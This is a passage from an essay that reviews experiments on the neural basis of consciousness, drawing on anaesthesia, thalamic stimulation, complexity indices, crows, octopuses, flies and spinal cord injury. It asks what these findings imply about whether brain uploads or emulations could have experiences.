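Suzuki and Larkum produced the same uncoupling without an anaesthetic, either by blocking certain receptors for glutamate and acetylcholine or by silencing part of the thalamus. *Dendritic integration theory* (2020) uses findings like these to argue that consciousness depends on loops between the thalamus and the cortex, and proposes a mechanism for this inside single cells. According to *Exploring complex and integrated information during sleep*, the dendrites also uncouple during sleep.

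Other experiments on mice support part of this picture. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* describes simultaneous recordings from the dendrites and cell bodies of layer 5 neurons, in which anaesthesia reduced activity in the dendrites by more than the change in the cell bodies would predict. Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022), in *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, found that these neurons begin to fire in synchrony under several anaesthetics, while other types of cortical cell do not. However, *Convergent Control of NREM Sleep and Anesthesia* identifies one type of layer 5 cell in the prefrontal cortex that becomes more active under anaesthesia, although most cortical neurons become less active.

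None of this shows that uncoupling makes the mice unconscious. A stronger experiment would be to recouple the dendrites of an anaesthetised mouse and see whether it woke up. To separate coupling from its effect on firing, researchers could instead leave the dendrites uncoupled and make the cell bodies fire as they would with working dendrites. If the mouse woke up, the firing would be enough, at least for waking behaviour.

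For uploads, these experiments bear most clearly on how detailed the neuron models need to be. A model that treats each neuron as a single point would leave this mechanism out, because it has no top and bottom to uncouple. The fifth level in Sandberg and Bostrom's list, which divides neurons into electrical compartments, could include it. So could a very simple model that gives each neuron two compartments with an adjustable connection between them. Klatzmann and Doerig similarly argue that although experiments have linked dendritic integration to consciousness, nobody has shown that a machine couldn't reproduce the features that matter.

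### Waking macaques with an electrode

In *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020) kept two macaques under stable anaesthesia for at least two hours. They then passed a current through the central lateral thalamus, a small region that exchanges signals with the deep layers of the frontal and parietal cortex. When the stimulation worked, the monkeys opened their eyes, blinked, reached out and pulled away from a pinch on the toe. They became unresponsive again after the current stopped.

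Across 261 periods of stimulation, the monkeys were clearly more aroused than before or afterwards, but the results varied widely. The researchers scored signs of waking and counted a score of 3 or more as success. At 50 pulses a second, 55 attempts succeeded, with an average score of 4.7, and 171 failed, with an average of 0.8. The electrode's position explained much of the difference. Sites near the centre of the region worked best, and a good site kept working on other days and with a different anaesthetic. Even at good sites, only 50 pulses a second reliably roused the monkeys. Some neurons in this region naturally fire about 40 to 50 times a second.

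Redinbaugh and colleagues also recorded 845 neurons in the thalamus and two areas of cortex. In the cortex, only deep-layer neurons fired less during sleep and anaesthesia than during wakefulness. Effective stimulation partly restored their firing in the parietal area. It also restored coordinated rhythms between cortical areas, including between the deep layers of the frontal area and the upper layers of the parietal area, a feedback route. These results fit well with the dendrite experiments.

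Other researchers have roused anaesthetised macaques in similar ways. *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* describes two monkeys with electrode contacts in the central thalamus and, for comparison, in a neighbouring region. In *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, 180 pulses a second woke monkeys and partly reversed the drug's effects on their brain activity, so the rate doesn't have to be 50 a second. In *Frequency-selective control of cortical and subcortical networks by central thalamus*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2015) stimulated the central thalamus of rats with light instead of electricity, and 40 and 100 pulses a second activated large parts of the forebrain.

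Stimulating the thalamus with the wrong pattern of pulses can impair consciousness. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which slow pulses of light made animals stop what they were doing, and another in which a current in the same region gave an awake primate lapses resembling absence seizures. The effect seems to depend on the pattern of signals the thalamus sends out, not just on whether it is active.

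A regular train of pulses from a metal electrode is a crude substitute for the brain's own arousal signals, yet it woke the monkeys, which is some evidence that reproducing their effect is enough. Different chemicals can also undo an anaesthetic's effect on the thalamus. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes rats in which high doses of isoflurane reduced the thalamus's sustained response to whisker movement to a brief one. Drugs that strengthened excitation or blocked inhibition restored the sustained response in most of the neurons. In both cases, though, the researchers replaced only one input, and everything it acted on was living tissue, so the results are compatible with the view that the tissue itself matters.

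Simulations can reproduce part of the macaque result. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* describes a model of the macaque brain based on the connections between its regions. The researchers adjusted the model until its activity resembled that of an anaesthetised monkey, then made either the central or the ventrolateral thalamus more excitable. Both changes raised a statistical measure of integrated information, and the central thalamus had the larger effect, as in real monkeys. The model is far coarser than an upload would be, and few people would say that it became conscious. Systems that have no experience can probably still show signs of consciousness in their activity, so finding these signs in an upload would not settle whether it has experiences.

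### Complexity after a magnetic pulse

An anaesthetised monkey can't describe what it feels, and neither can many patients with severe brain damage. In 2013, Adenauer Casali and colleagues drew on integrated information theory to introduce the perturbational complexity index, which tries to detect consciousness without relying on behaviour. A magnetic coil on the scalp sends a pulse into the cortex, and an EEG records how the response spreads. The researchers repeat the pulse many times and keep only the activity it reliably causes. They turn this into a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment, and measure how much an algorithm can compress the grid.

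If only one spot responds, or the whole cortex responds in the same way, the grid is repetitive and compresses well, so the index is low. The index is high if many areas respond and each responds differently. Random activity doesn't raise it much, because it varies from pulse to pulse and averages out.

In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues used the index on 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, whose own reports showed whether they had been conscious. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious and unconscious conditions perfectly. They then tested patients who couldn't communicate reliably. Of 38 patients diagnosed as minimally conscious, 36 scored above the threshold, as did 9 of 43 diagnosed as vegetative. Those 9 may therefore have had experiences that they couldn't show.

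In 2015, Simone Sarasso and colleagues made 18 volunteers unresponsive with propofol, xenon or ketamine, giving each drug to six people. Those given propofol or xenon scored low on the index and afterwards reported no experiences. Those given ketamine scored as high as when they were awake, and reported vivid dreams. The index therefore seems to track experience and not just responsiveness. The ketamine result also complicates the case for dendrites, because if ketamine alone uncouples them in people as it does in mice, people can have experiences without the coupling. But the doses may not be comparable, and researchers often give animals ketamine together with another sedative.

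An upload would need the effect that the index measures, but engineers could test for it in two ways. They could apply a simulated pulse to the simulated cortex and calculate the index from the response. A faithful emulation of an awake person should score above 0.31, because it should respond as that person's brain would. They could also disturb the physical processors and measure how the disturbance spread through the machine, which might give a completely different result. A computational functionalist would care about the first measurement and a defender of integrated information theory about the second. The threshold can't show which of them is right, because it was set by testing people, whose brains both produced the response and had the experiences.

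### A joint test of two theories

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, run by a group called Cogitate. It compared integrated information theory with global workspace theory. According to workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for many processes to use. Workspace theorists expect this to happen in a sudden burst of activity, called ignition, in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Supporters of integrated information theory think that experience depends mainly on the back of the cortex.

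Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as success or failure, and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The team scanned 120 participants with functional MRI and recorded the magnetic fields of another 102 participants' brains. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Participants watched for particular targets, which let the researchers separate seeing a picture from using it in the task.

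| What the team tested | Prediction of integrated information theory | Prediction of global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents what someone sees | Mainly at the back; adding prefrontal activity gives no more information | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas showed whether a picture was a face or an object; the back showed which way a face pointed, but the prefrontal cortex mostly did not |
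| How the representation lasts | Activity at the back continues for as long as the picture is visible | Prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and when it disappears | Activity at the back continued for category but not for orientation; prefrontal bursts came at the start but not at the end |
| Which areas synchronise | Early and later visual areas, for as long as the picture is visible | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex appeared only in an exploratory analysis |

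The most serious failure for global workspace theory was the missing burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. The team could detect such bursts, because it found them in visual areas, and the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the same pictures appeared. Participants' experience clearly changed when a blank screen replaced a picture, so on this theory the workspace should have updated.

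The most serious failure for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. This result is less secure because only 12 of the electrodes in one key analysis were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The theory passed the agreed test on duration, but only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was visible.

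Neither side gave up its theory, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace supporters have published their own interpretation of the results. A follow-up plan, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), no longer counts the final burst as a direct prediction of workspace theory, because the burst should occur only if someone is aware that the picture has gone. In the plan, workspace theory also predicts that activity continues while a picture is visible, whereas in the first experiment its supporters had expected the brain to store the picture silently between the two bursts. These changes may be reasonable, but they also make the theory harder to refute with the results that challenged it.

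In the follow-up, Gibbons and colleagues plan to silence prefrontal areas in mice with light and disrupt them in macaques with electrical stimulation, then check whether the back of the brain still represents what the animals see or hear. This is closer to an experiment that removes consciousness than Cogitate was, since Cogitate could only record activity that accompanied experience. The follow-up could show whether the rest of the cortex depends on the prefrontal areas.

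Supporters of the two theories disagree about whether uploads on ordinary computers would have experiences, so a clear win for either theory would have been important here. But Ferrante and colleagues point out that they tested each theory's claims about the brain, not its mathematical or computational core. A supporter of the workspace theory could move the workspace to a different part of the cortex and still believe that the right broadcasting is enough for experience, in silicon as well as in neurons, while a supporter of the other theory could drop the prediction about synchrony and still believe that experience depends on physical causal structure. The results are more useful for checking emulations, which should show the same sustained activity at the back of the cortex and the same brief prefrontal response as real brains.

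### Electric fields around neurons

Active neurons produce weak electric fields that reach nearby cells without crossing a synapse. In 2011, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues applied fields like these to slices of rat cortex and recorded from individual neurons. The fields changed the voltage at the cell body by less than half a millivolt, which is usually far too little to make a neuron fire. But neurons that were already firing began to fire in time with the field, especially when it fluctuated fewer than eight times a second.

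In 2019, Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues found that slow waves could spread through slices of hippocampus even without synaptic transmission, and that an applied electric field could block them. In 2022, Matthew Krause and colleagues reported that weak alternating currents changed the timing of spikes in living macaques, often by making the spikes less synchronized with the brain's own rhythm. None of these experiments tested whether electric fields affect consciousness, but they give people building brain emulations a reason to simulate the fields, which a wiring diagram leaves out. A computer can calculate the field from the simulated currents, and then its effect on each simulated neuron.

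Some theorists think the brain's electromagnetic field itself has experiences. Johnjoe McFadden has argued since 2002 that this field unites information scattered across many neurons and influences how those neurons fire. If he is right, simulating the field isn't enough, because the computer's real field has a very different shape. A neuromorphic chip wouldn't necessarily be better, since engineers try to stop the fields of neighbouring circuits from interfering. The hardware would need a real field with the right structure, and circuits that responded to it. It wouldn't need anything specific to mammals, because all nervous systems produce fields.

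In the 1950s, researchers tried to test an earlier field theory. Karl Lashley and colleagues put gold foil and gold pins in the visual cortex of monkeys to distort its electrical currents, and Roger Sperry did similar work on cats with metal wires and mica sheets. The animals could still recognise visual patterns. This counts against the idea that vision depends on the precise shape of the field, although the distortions may have been too local to matter.

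Cancelling the field as the brain produces it would be more precise. In 2010, Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick did something close to this in slices of ferret cortex. They measured the activity and immediately applied a field that either strengthened or opposed the natural one. The slow rhythm became more regular when they strengthened the field and less regular when they opposed it. If researchers could cancel the field in awake people and correct any changes in firing, a difference in what people reported would show that the field had effects an emulation had missed. If the reports stayed the same, McFadden could still say that the experience had changed.

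### Microtubules and quantum collapse

The mathematician Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff look for consciousness inside neurons, in microtubules. These are tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape and carry materials from place to place. In their theory, called orchestrated objective reduction, the proteins that form the tubes enter quantum superpositions, in which they are in more than one state at once. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, explain that a superposition collapses by itself after a time *t*:

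*t* = ħ / *E*

Here ħ is a constant from quantum physics, and *E* is the gravitational energy associated with separating the superposed states. The more protein takes part, the larger *E* is and the sooner the collapse happens. In their theory, each collapse is a moment of experience. Penrose and Hameroff originally set *t* at 25 milliseconds to match brain rhythms of 40 cycles a second. This would require about 20 billion of the protein units. Since 2014 they have also considered a ten-millionth of a second, which would require about 10¹⁵ units, or roughly one in ten thousand of those in the brain. Penrose also argues from a theorem by Kurt Gödel that no computation can reproduce human understanding. If he is right, an ordinary digital upload could not have human understanding.

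The theory predicts that drugs that stabilise microtubules make anaesthetics less effective. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this on eight male rats. They placed each rat in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane and timed how long it took before the rat could no longer get up when turned on its back, which is the standard sign of unconsciousness in rodents. After an injection of epothilone B, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average, and seven of the eight took longer than before. The people doing the timing didn't know which injections contained the drug.

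The design has a serious weakness because every session with the drug came after the sessions without it. Rats may become used to isoflurane, so they might have slowed down even without the drug. Four other rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds between their early and late sessions, though over about 70 days, much longer than the drug sessions lasted. Khan and colleagues' most cautious estimate is that growing tolerance accounted for about 40 of the 69 seconds in the main experiment. They consider this too little to explain the result, and the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

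But the 69-second figure depends heavily on eight unusually long or short times. Without them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the delay runs from 13 to 43 seconds, and 40 seconds of tolerance could explain a delay almost anywhere in that range. A group of rats on the same schedule without the drug would have made the result much easier to trust.

Ma and Wang report that an independent 2025 study of mice broadly replicated the effect using other drugs that act on microtubules. *Conscious active inference II*, by a member of the rat team, calls this a dramatic confirmation, but Ma and Wang still want larger, preregistered experiments in independent laboratories. Evidence from people is weaker. Patients who had taken microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy needed more opioids during breast cancer surgery, but not significantly more anaesthetic.

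Microtubules probably influence how animals respond to isoflurane, but that is far from showing that quantum events in them produce experience. Microtubules transport materials around the cell, so a drug that binds to them could affect synapses in ordinary ways, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. Isoflurane also has other targets. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* reports that mice resist the anaesthetic if they have a mutation that stops it from activating a calcium channel inside their cells. Changing any one of several targets may alter the dose an animal needs without showing what consciousness is.

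Critics also doubt that superpositions could last long enough in warm, wet tissue. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that they would survive for about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Defenders replied in 2002 that he had used the wrong distance between the superposed states, and Khan and colleagues give the corrected time as 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. (Ma and Wang attribute a figure of 10⁻¹⁶ seconds to the same reply, but the defenders argued for the longer time.) The corrected time is still far shorter than the 25 milliseconds in the original theory, but it would be enough for the newer version. Experiments on microtubules outside the brain have found quantum states that last about 10⁻⁸ seconds, a tenth of what the newer version needs. In these experiments, anaesthetics shorten the distance that energy travels along the tubes, as the theory predicts, but nobody has established that this happens in a living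 brain.

Comparing isotopes of an element is a neater way to look for quantum effects, because they have almost the same chemistry but can differ in nuclear spin, a quantum property. According to Ma and Wang, xenon isotopes with nuclear spin are weaker anaesthetics in mice than those without it, but two calcium isotopes that differ in spin had the same effect on anaesthetised mice. The calcium result counts against a separate theory about nuclear spins in phosphorus, and the xenon result could have several explanations. If the xenon result holds up, an emulation that ignored spin would get the effect of at least one drug slightly wrong. Its makers could correct this by adjusting how strongly each xenon isotope acts, without using quantum hardware.

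A working upload would test Penrose and Hameroff's theory more directly. It would also test Kleiner and Ludwig's premise that consciousness affects how a system behaves. If an emulation that left out the quantum collapses reasoned and talked just as the original person did, Penrose's argument that understanding can't be computed would be wrong. Someone could still hold that the upload felt nothing because no real collapses occurred in it. Even if experience does need microtubules, that wouldn't by itself limit experience to mammals, since plants and yeast have microtubules too.

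## Evidence from animals with other kinds of brain

Mice, macaques and people all have a six-layered neocortex, so experiments on them can't show whether experience needs one. Good evidence that an animal without a neocortex feels something would settle the question, but it is hard to find.

### Crows that report what they see

Some birds can learn to report what they saw. Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, trained two carrion crows to report whether a grey square had appeared on a dark screen. A square appeared in half the trials, for 0.3 seconds and at one of several brightnesses. The crows noticed the faintest squares only about half the time.

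After a 2.5-second delay, a coloured cue showed the crows how to answer. If the cue was red, nodding meant there had been a square and keeping still meant there hadn't. If it was blue, the meanings were reversed. The crows couldn't know which colour was coming, so they couldn't plan a movement during the delay. Any brain activity during the delay that matched their later answer was therefore not preparation for a nod.

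The researchers recorded 480 neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a bird brain area that functions much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex. At first, activity mainly reflected the square's brightness. Later it reflected what the crow would report. Wagener and Nieder reanalysed the same recordings in *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*, looking at neurons that distinguished a bright square from a blank screen. Of those active around the time of the square, 14 per cent also responded differently to equally faint squares depending on the crow's answer. Of those active during the delay, 28 per cent did.

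The effect in each neuron was modest. Suppose you compare a trial in which the crow reported a faint square with one in which it missed one. During the delay, a typical neuron of this kind would fire more in the expected trial about 65 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. That figure is probably too high, because Wagener and Nieder had selected the neurons for showing this difference. They did not use false alarms, in which a crow reported a square that wasn't there, to select the neurons. When they compared false alarms with correct reports of a blank screen, the figure was about 55 per cent, which is only slightly above chance but statistically significant.

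Some of the neurons fired more when the crow reported seeing nothing. Researchers had previously found such neurons only in primates, possibly because they depended on a layered neocortex. Crows don't have one, so finding these neurons in crows counts against that explanation.

The crows may not have had visual experiences. *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* (Gutfreund, 2024) argues that they were deciding whether a square had appeared, which an animal could do without feeling anything. Every animal has to make choices based on unreliable signals, and those choices must show up somewhere in its brain. The crows also got food for being right, so a bird with a slight hunch but no visual experience would have done best to act on the hunch.

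Gutfreund raises the same objection to an experiment on macaques by Ben-Haim and colleagues. A square appeared on one side of a screen just before a target appeared on the other. When the square lasted 400 milliseconds, the monkeys learned to use it to find the target faster. When it lasted 17 milliseconds, it drew their attention to the wrong side and slowed them down. People showed the same pattern and said they had seen only the longer squares. Gutfreund says we can conclude that the monkeys also saw only the longer squares only if we assume that an animal that responds like a human has similar experiences.

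This is a reason to be agnostic about all animals other than humans. It doesn't support the view that experience needs a mammalian brain, because defending that view requires a reason to believe that the monkeys have experiences while doubting that the crows do. If resemblance to humans counts as evidence, the crows also resemble humans in many ways.

### How a bird's forebrain is built

The last common ancestor of crows and humans lived about 320 million years ago. The upper part of the forebrain is called the pallium, and in mammals most of it is neocortex. For a long time anatomists thought the bird pallium consisted of clusters of cells without layers. If they had been right, the crow experiment would have been very strong evidence that experience doesn't need layers.

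But in the same issue of *Science*, Stacho and colleagues used polarised light to map the directions of nerve fibres in bird brains. They found layers and columns in the sensory areas, with similar circuits repeated across them, much as in the neocortex. Güntürkün (2021), in *The conscious crow*, therefore thinks it is too early to reject the idea that consciousness comes from cortex-like circuits.

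The NCL, where the neurons followed the crows' reports, has no such layers. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, suggest that layers help process the senses by letting many specialised circuits work on the same map of the visual field, but that conscious processing doesn't need them. As they recognise, this assumes that a crow's experience arises at least partly in the NCL. On theories that locate visual experience in the sensory areas, the experience would arise in layered tissue, and the NCL might only store the crow's answer. So the crows are fairly good evidence that experience doesn't need a mammalian neocortex, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't need any layered sensory circuits.

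Bird and mammal brains also have similar long-range connections. In both, a few densely connected hubs exchange signals with many specialised areas, and the NCL is one of the hubs. Global workspace theory requires this sort of network, and an emulation can copy it. Integrated information theory is harder to apply to birds. According to Maldarelli and Güntürkün, researchers have measured the perturbational complexity index in rodents but not yet in birds, and nobody has found in birds the grid-like arrangement of cells that the theory associates with consciousness.

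The University of Tübingen's *Tübingen researchers show conscious processes in birds' brains for the first time* reports that Nieder thinks birds and mammals either inherited conscious perception from their common ancestor or evolved it separately. Separate evolution would be stronger evidence that uploads could have experiences, since experience would have evolved more than once. If birds and mammals inherited it, their brains might still rely on the same ancient mechanism, and the differences between them would show less about how much that mechanism can vary.

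### Octopuses, insects and the New York Declaration

Octopuses are a more severe test than birds because their last common ancestor with us lived much earlier, and only about a third of their 500 million neurons are in the brain. In 2021, Robyn Crook gave octopuses a standard test for pain in laboratory rats. She let each octopus choose between two chambers, then injected some with acetic acid and kept them in the chamber they had preferred, which they afterwards avoided. When she gave the injured octopuses a local anaesthetic in the other chamber, they came to prefer that one. Octopuses given harmless salt water instead of acid showed neither change in preference.

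A reflex could make an animal pull away from acid, but not later seek out the place where the acid's effects had stopped. The simplest explanation is that the acid injection hurt and the anaesthetic relieved the pain. Andrews, Birch and colleagues (2024), in *Background to the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, point out that we would readily draw this conclusion about a rat. They also describe cuttlefish that could indicate three hours later whether they had seen or smelled a particular prey animal.

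The evidence for insects is more scattered. Bumblebees roll small wooden balls for no apparent reward, and do it more when they are relaxed. Fruit flies have two kinds of sleep, one quiet and one in which the brain stays active. Paulk, Stacey and colleagues (2014), in *Selective attention in the honeybee optic lobes precedes behavioral choices*, recorded from bees that walked in place while looking at virtual objects. Brain activity linked to an object increased when the bee controlled its movement. These findings make insects look less like simple machines, but none points to a recognisable feeling as clearly as the octopus result.

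Andrews and colleagues helped organise the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, a short statement launched in April 2024. According to the text reproduced in Silene's *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), there is "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. The declaration adds that it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect those animals.

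News coverage sometimes overstated the second claim, and Quanta Magazine's headline *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) went well beyond it. Andrews and colleagues use "realistic possibility" to mean a chance high enough to justify more research and serious thought about the animals' welfare. They give no number, and they say that words such as "proof" would be inappropriate even for mammals and birds.

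Hakwan Lau thinks the declaration still overstates the evidence. He argues in *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* (The Transmitter) that the experiments show flexible behaviour, which can occur without experience. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can guess what is there, avoid obstacles and learn to react to threats. Lau adds that even decapitated insects show some signs of learning. He also questions how wide the agreement is, because the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and others doubt that researchers have shown consciousness in rodents.

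Blindsight shows that some fairly impressive abilities don't guarantee experience. It is a weaker objection when the evidence consists of many abilities in the same animal, as it roughly does for birds. Lau's caution seems right for insects, and any argument from flies about what experience requires assumes that flies have experiences, which is only a possibility.

The declaration also covers only animals. Its first signatories included Chalmers, Koch, Seth and Godfrey-Smith, who disagree about whether software could have experiences. They can agree about octopuses because an octopus has a body, a metabolism and a large nervous system with dense feedback, and each of them considers at least one of these important for experience.

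### Rhythms in the fly brain

Godfrey-Smith thinks that if animals with and without a cortex both show attention and a difference between sleep and waking, researchers should look for the basis of experience in how nervous systems work in general. He therefore focuses on the combination of synaptic signals and large-scale electrical rhythms. The rhythms come largely from ions crossing cell membranes in amounts too small to trigger a spike.

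*Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms* (Godfrey-Smith, 2024) calls this view the neural dynamics of subjectivity. In this account, experience also requires a point of view, which animals have because they sense the world, act in it and connect the two.

Godfrey-Smith suggests that rhythms would matter because they fit the way experience feels as a whole. At any moment, one thing may hold your attention while your posture, mood and energy level affect how everything else feels. A diffuse pattern that spans the brain would naturally have this character, because every sense and many bodily conditions could disturb it at once. He thinks Block's proposal about electrochemical signalling lacks a similar link to how experience feels.

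Much of his evidence comes from flies. In 2003, Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved a shape through a fly's field of view while recording from its brain. They found a response at 20 to 30 cycles a second and a slower one. The faster response depended on the object's shape and on whether the fly associated the object with a reward, while the slower one depended on how the object was lit against its background. When the flies were in a sleep-like state, the faster response was much weaker, but the slower one wasn't. So the faster response seemed to be linked to attention to an object.

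A later experiment used flicker tags, a method that van Swinderen (2012), in *Competing visual flicker reveals attention-like rivalry in the fly brain*, borrowed from research on human attention. Each object on the screen flickers at its own rate, and the brain's response to an object contains the same rate. If one rate becomes stronger in the recording, the fly is probably attending to the matching object. This lets experimenters follow the fly's attention without relying on its movement alone.

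Grabowska, Jeans and colleagues (2020), in *Oscillations in the central brain of Drosophila are phase locked to attended visual features*, showed flies a large object and a small one flickering at different rates. Flies usually prefer large objects, and at first their brain activity matched the large object's flicker more closely. The team then paired the small object with light that switched on a reward circuit in the flies' brains. After that, the flies were more likely to attend to the small object. The brain's own rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second, faster than either flicker, also became phase-locked to the small object's flicker, meaning that the rhythm's peaks kept a steady timing relative to it.

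*Balancing Prediction and Surprise* (Van De Poll and van Swinderen, 2021) reports that activating the same chemical system also turns flies towards new objects, including ones they would normally avoid. The link between the rhythm and attention therefore isn't limited to objects that flies already like.

These experiments on attention are careful, but evidence of attention isn't enough to show experience. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, a review, raises the possibility that the rhythm reflects an automatic sorting of objects into good and bad. People can also attend to things without experiencing them, as when the 17-millisecond square drew the attention of volunteers who reported not seeing it. The reward circuit changed both the flies' attention and the rhythm, so the experiment doesn't show that the rhythm has any effect. A better test would disrupt only the rhythm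 and check whether the fly could still select an object.

Block raised a different objection with Godfrey-Smith. Electric lights and other sources of flicker constantly expose our brains to rhythms at various frequencies. If large-scale rhythms mattered a great deal to consciousness, we would expect flicker to have obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and doesn't answer it.

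In the fly recordings, the flicker appeared alongside the flies' own faster rhythm and didn't replace it, so ordinary lights might add a signal to the visual system without much disturbing the brain-wide pattern. That would make Block's objection less damaging, but Godfrey-Smith would still lack positive evidence that changing the large-scale rhythms changes what a person reports.

### Realising the rhythms in a machine

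Godfrey-Smith concludes that an artificial system would have to physically have these properties, not just model them. It would need diffuse patterns of activity physically similar to those in brains, a network of more specific connections, and senses that could disturb the patterns. An emulated fly on an ordinary computer wouldn't qualify, even if the emulation calculated every rhythm correctly. Many neuromorphic chips might not either. Their artificial neurons send spikes to one another, which provides the network, but the chips would also need large-scale activity that the neurons both produced and responded to.

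IAI News introduced his 2026 essay, *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, by saying that artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce these rhythms. He was more open in a 2023 talk, where he said people may well be able to build such a system.

The fly experiments suggest that a brain's rhythms help it to select objects. An accurate simulation of the rhythms would help a simulated brain to do the same, so the experiments don't support the step from modelling the rhythms to realising them in hardware. The point about how a moment of experience feels has a similar limit, because a simulated pattern could also respond to many simulated senses at once. To show that the hardware itself needs the rhythms, Godfrey-Smith has to rely on the general argument against treating a simulation as the real thing. The fly experiments do give engineers a reason to include the rhythms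 in an emulation, at least where neurons respond to them.

It is also unclear how much experience the rhythms would bring. Godfrey-Smith says that flies, which have about 200,000 neurons, have these rhythms, and that even *Hydra*, a tiny relative of jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons, has large-scale patterns of this kind. Few people are confident that *Hydra* feels anything. He accepts that there may be no sharp line between animals that have experiences and animals that don't. On that view, a machine with the right rhythms might be a borderline case, and the rhythms wouldn't be enough to give an upload a human's experiences.

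### Every one of these animals has neurons

Comparing species can show that experience doesn't need a feature only if some animal has experiences without it. Crows lack a six-layered neocortex, and octopuses and flies lack a vertebrate forebrain, but all of them have living neurons, move ions across membranes and keep their cells alive by metabolism. Some animals with very different brains also share quite specific chemistry with us. Andrews and colleagues describe crayfish that avoided brightly lit paths after electric shocks but explored them again when given benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe to people for anxiety.

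The comparisons therefore help to show whether experience depends on a particular brain layout, but they can't show whether it depends on living tissue. This limits their use for judging uploads, because an emulation keeps the layout but not the living tissue.

Functionalists can say that such different brains have experiences because they do similar things, while biological naturalists can say it is because they are all made of living neurons. Both explanations fit the animals equally well. The variety of layouts is perhaps slightly encouraging for functionalists, since it shows that brains can be organised very differently and still have experiences, but rearranging neurons is a much smaller change than replacing them with silicon.

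## Clinical evidence on how body and chemistry shape experience

Even if an upload has experiences, they could differ from the original person's, with weaker fear, for example, or no pain. Some people have lost one thing that normally shapes human experience while keeping the rest. An injury may have cut off most of the signals from their body, or a mutation may have left them without one particular protein. Unlike animals, these people can describe what they feel, so their reports give some idea of what an upload would lose if its makers left out the same thing.

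### Fear and anger after spinal cord injury

In 1884, William James proposed that an emotion is the perception of a change in the body. On this view, you are afraid because you feel your heart pounding. Seth has a similar modern view, that emotions are what it feels like to regulate the body. Both views suggest that people with a severed spinal cord would have weaker emotions, because their brains can no longer feel or control much of their bodies. An upload without a body would be a more extreme case.

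*Some effects of spinal cord lesions on experienced emotional feelings* (Hohmann, 1966) reported roughly what James would have predicted. Hohmann, a paraplegic psychologist, interviewed 25 men with injuries at different heights on the spinal cord. Most reported less anger, fear and sexual excitement than before, and the drop tended to be larger in men with higher injuries, which cut off feeling from more of the body. All five men with neck injuries said they felt less fear. One of them had dropped a cigarette in bed, out of reach, while alone at home, and was surprised after putting it out that he hadn't felt afraid. But 23 of the 25 men had become more sentimental, with tears or a lump in the throat at films, church services and goodbyes. Those bodily changes happen above the injury, where the men could still feel them.

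Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues repeated the study with 37 patients and got a different result (*Spinal cord lesions, peripheral feedback, and intensities of emotional feelings*, 1991). They asked each patient to recall a fright from before the injury and a similar one from after it, and to do the same for anger. The patients then marked which statements on a questionnaire applied to each episode. Some statements described bodily feelings, such as shaky hands, and others thoughts and urges, such as wanting comfort. The table gives the average scores of the 23 patients who could recall two comparable frights and the 32 who could recall two comparable episodes of anger.

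| | Before injury | After injury |
|---|---|---|
| Fear: thoughts and urges | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Fear: bodily feelings | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Anger: thoughts and urges | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| Anger: bodily feelings | 4.7 | 4.8 |

Only the first increase was statistically significant. Patients with higher injuries reported less bodily fear, but the mental side of their fear was no weaker. When all 37 patients rated how their emotions had changed, the average change was towards stronger emotion on 18 of 20 scales, and the pattern was similar among the 14 with neck injuries. Some patients described emotional feelings in parts of the body where they had no sensation. A brain that has spent decades with a body can apparently produce some bodily feelings by itself, and an upload would start with a copy of such a brain.

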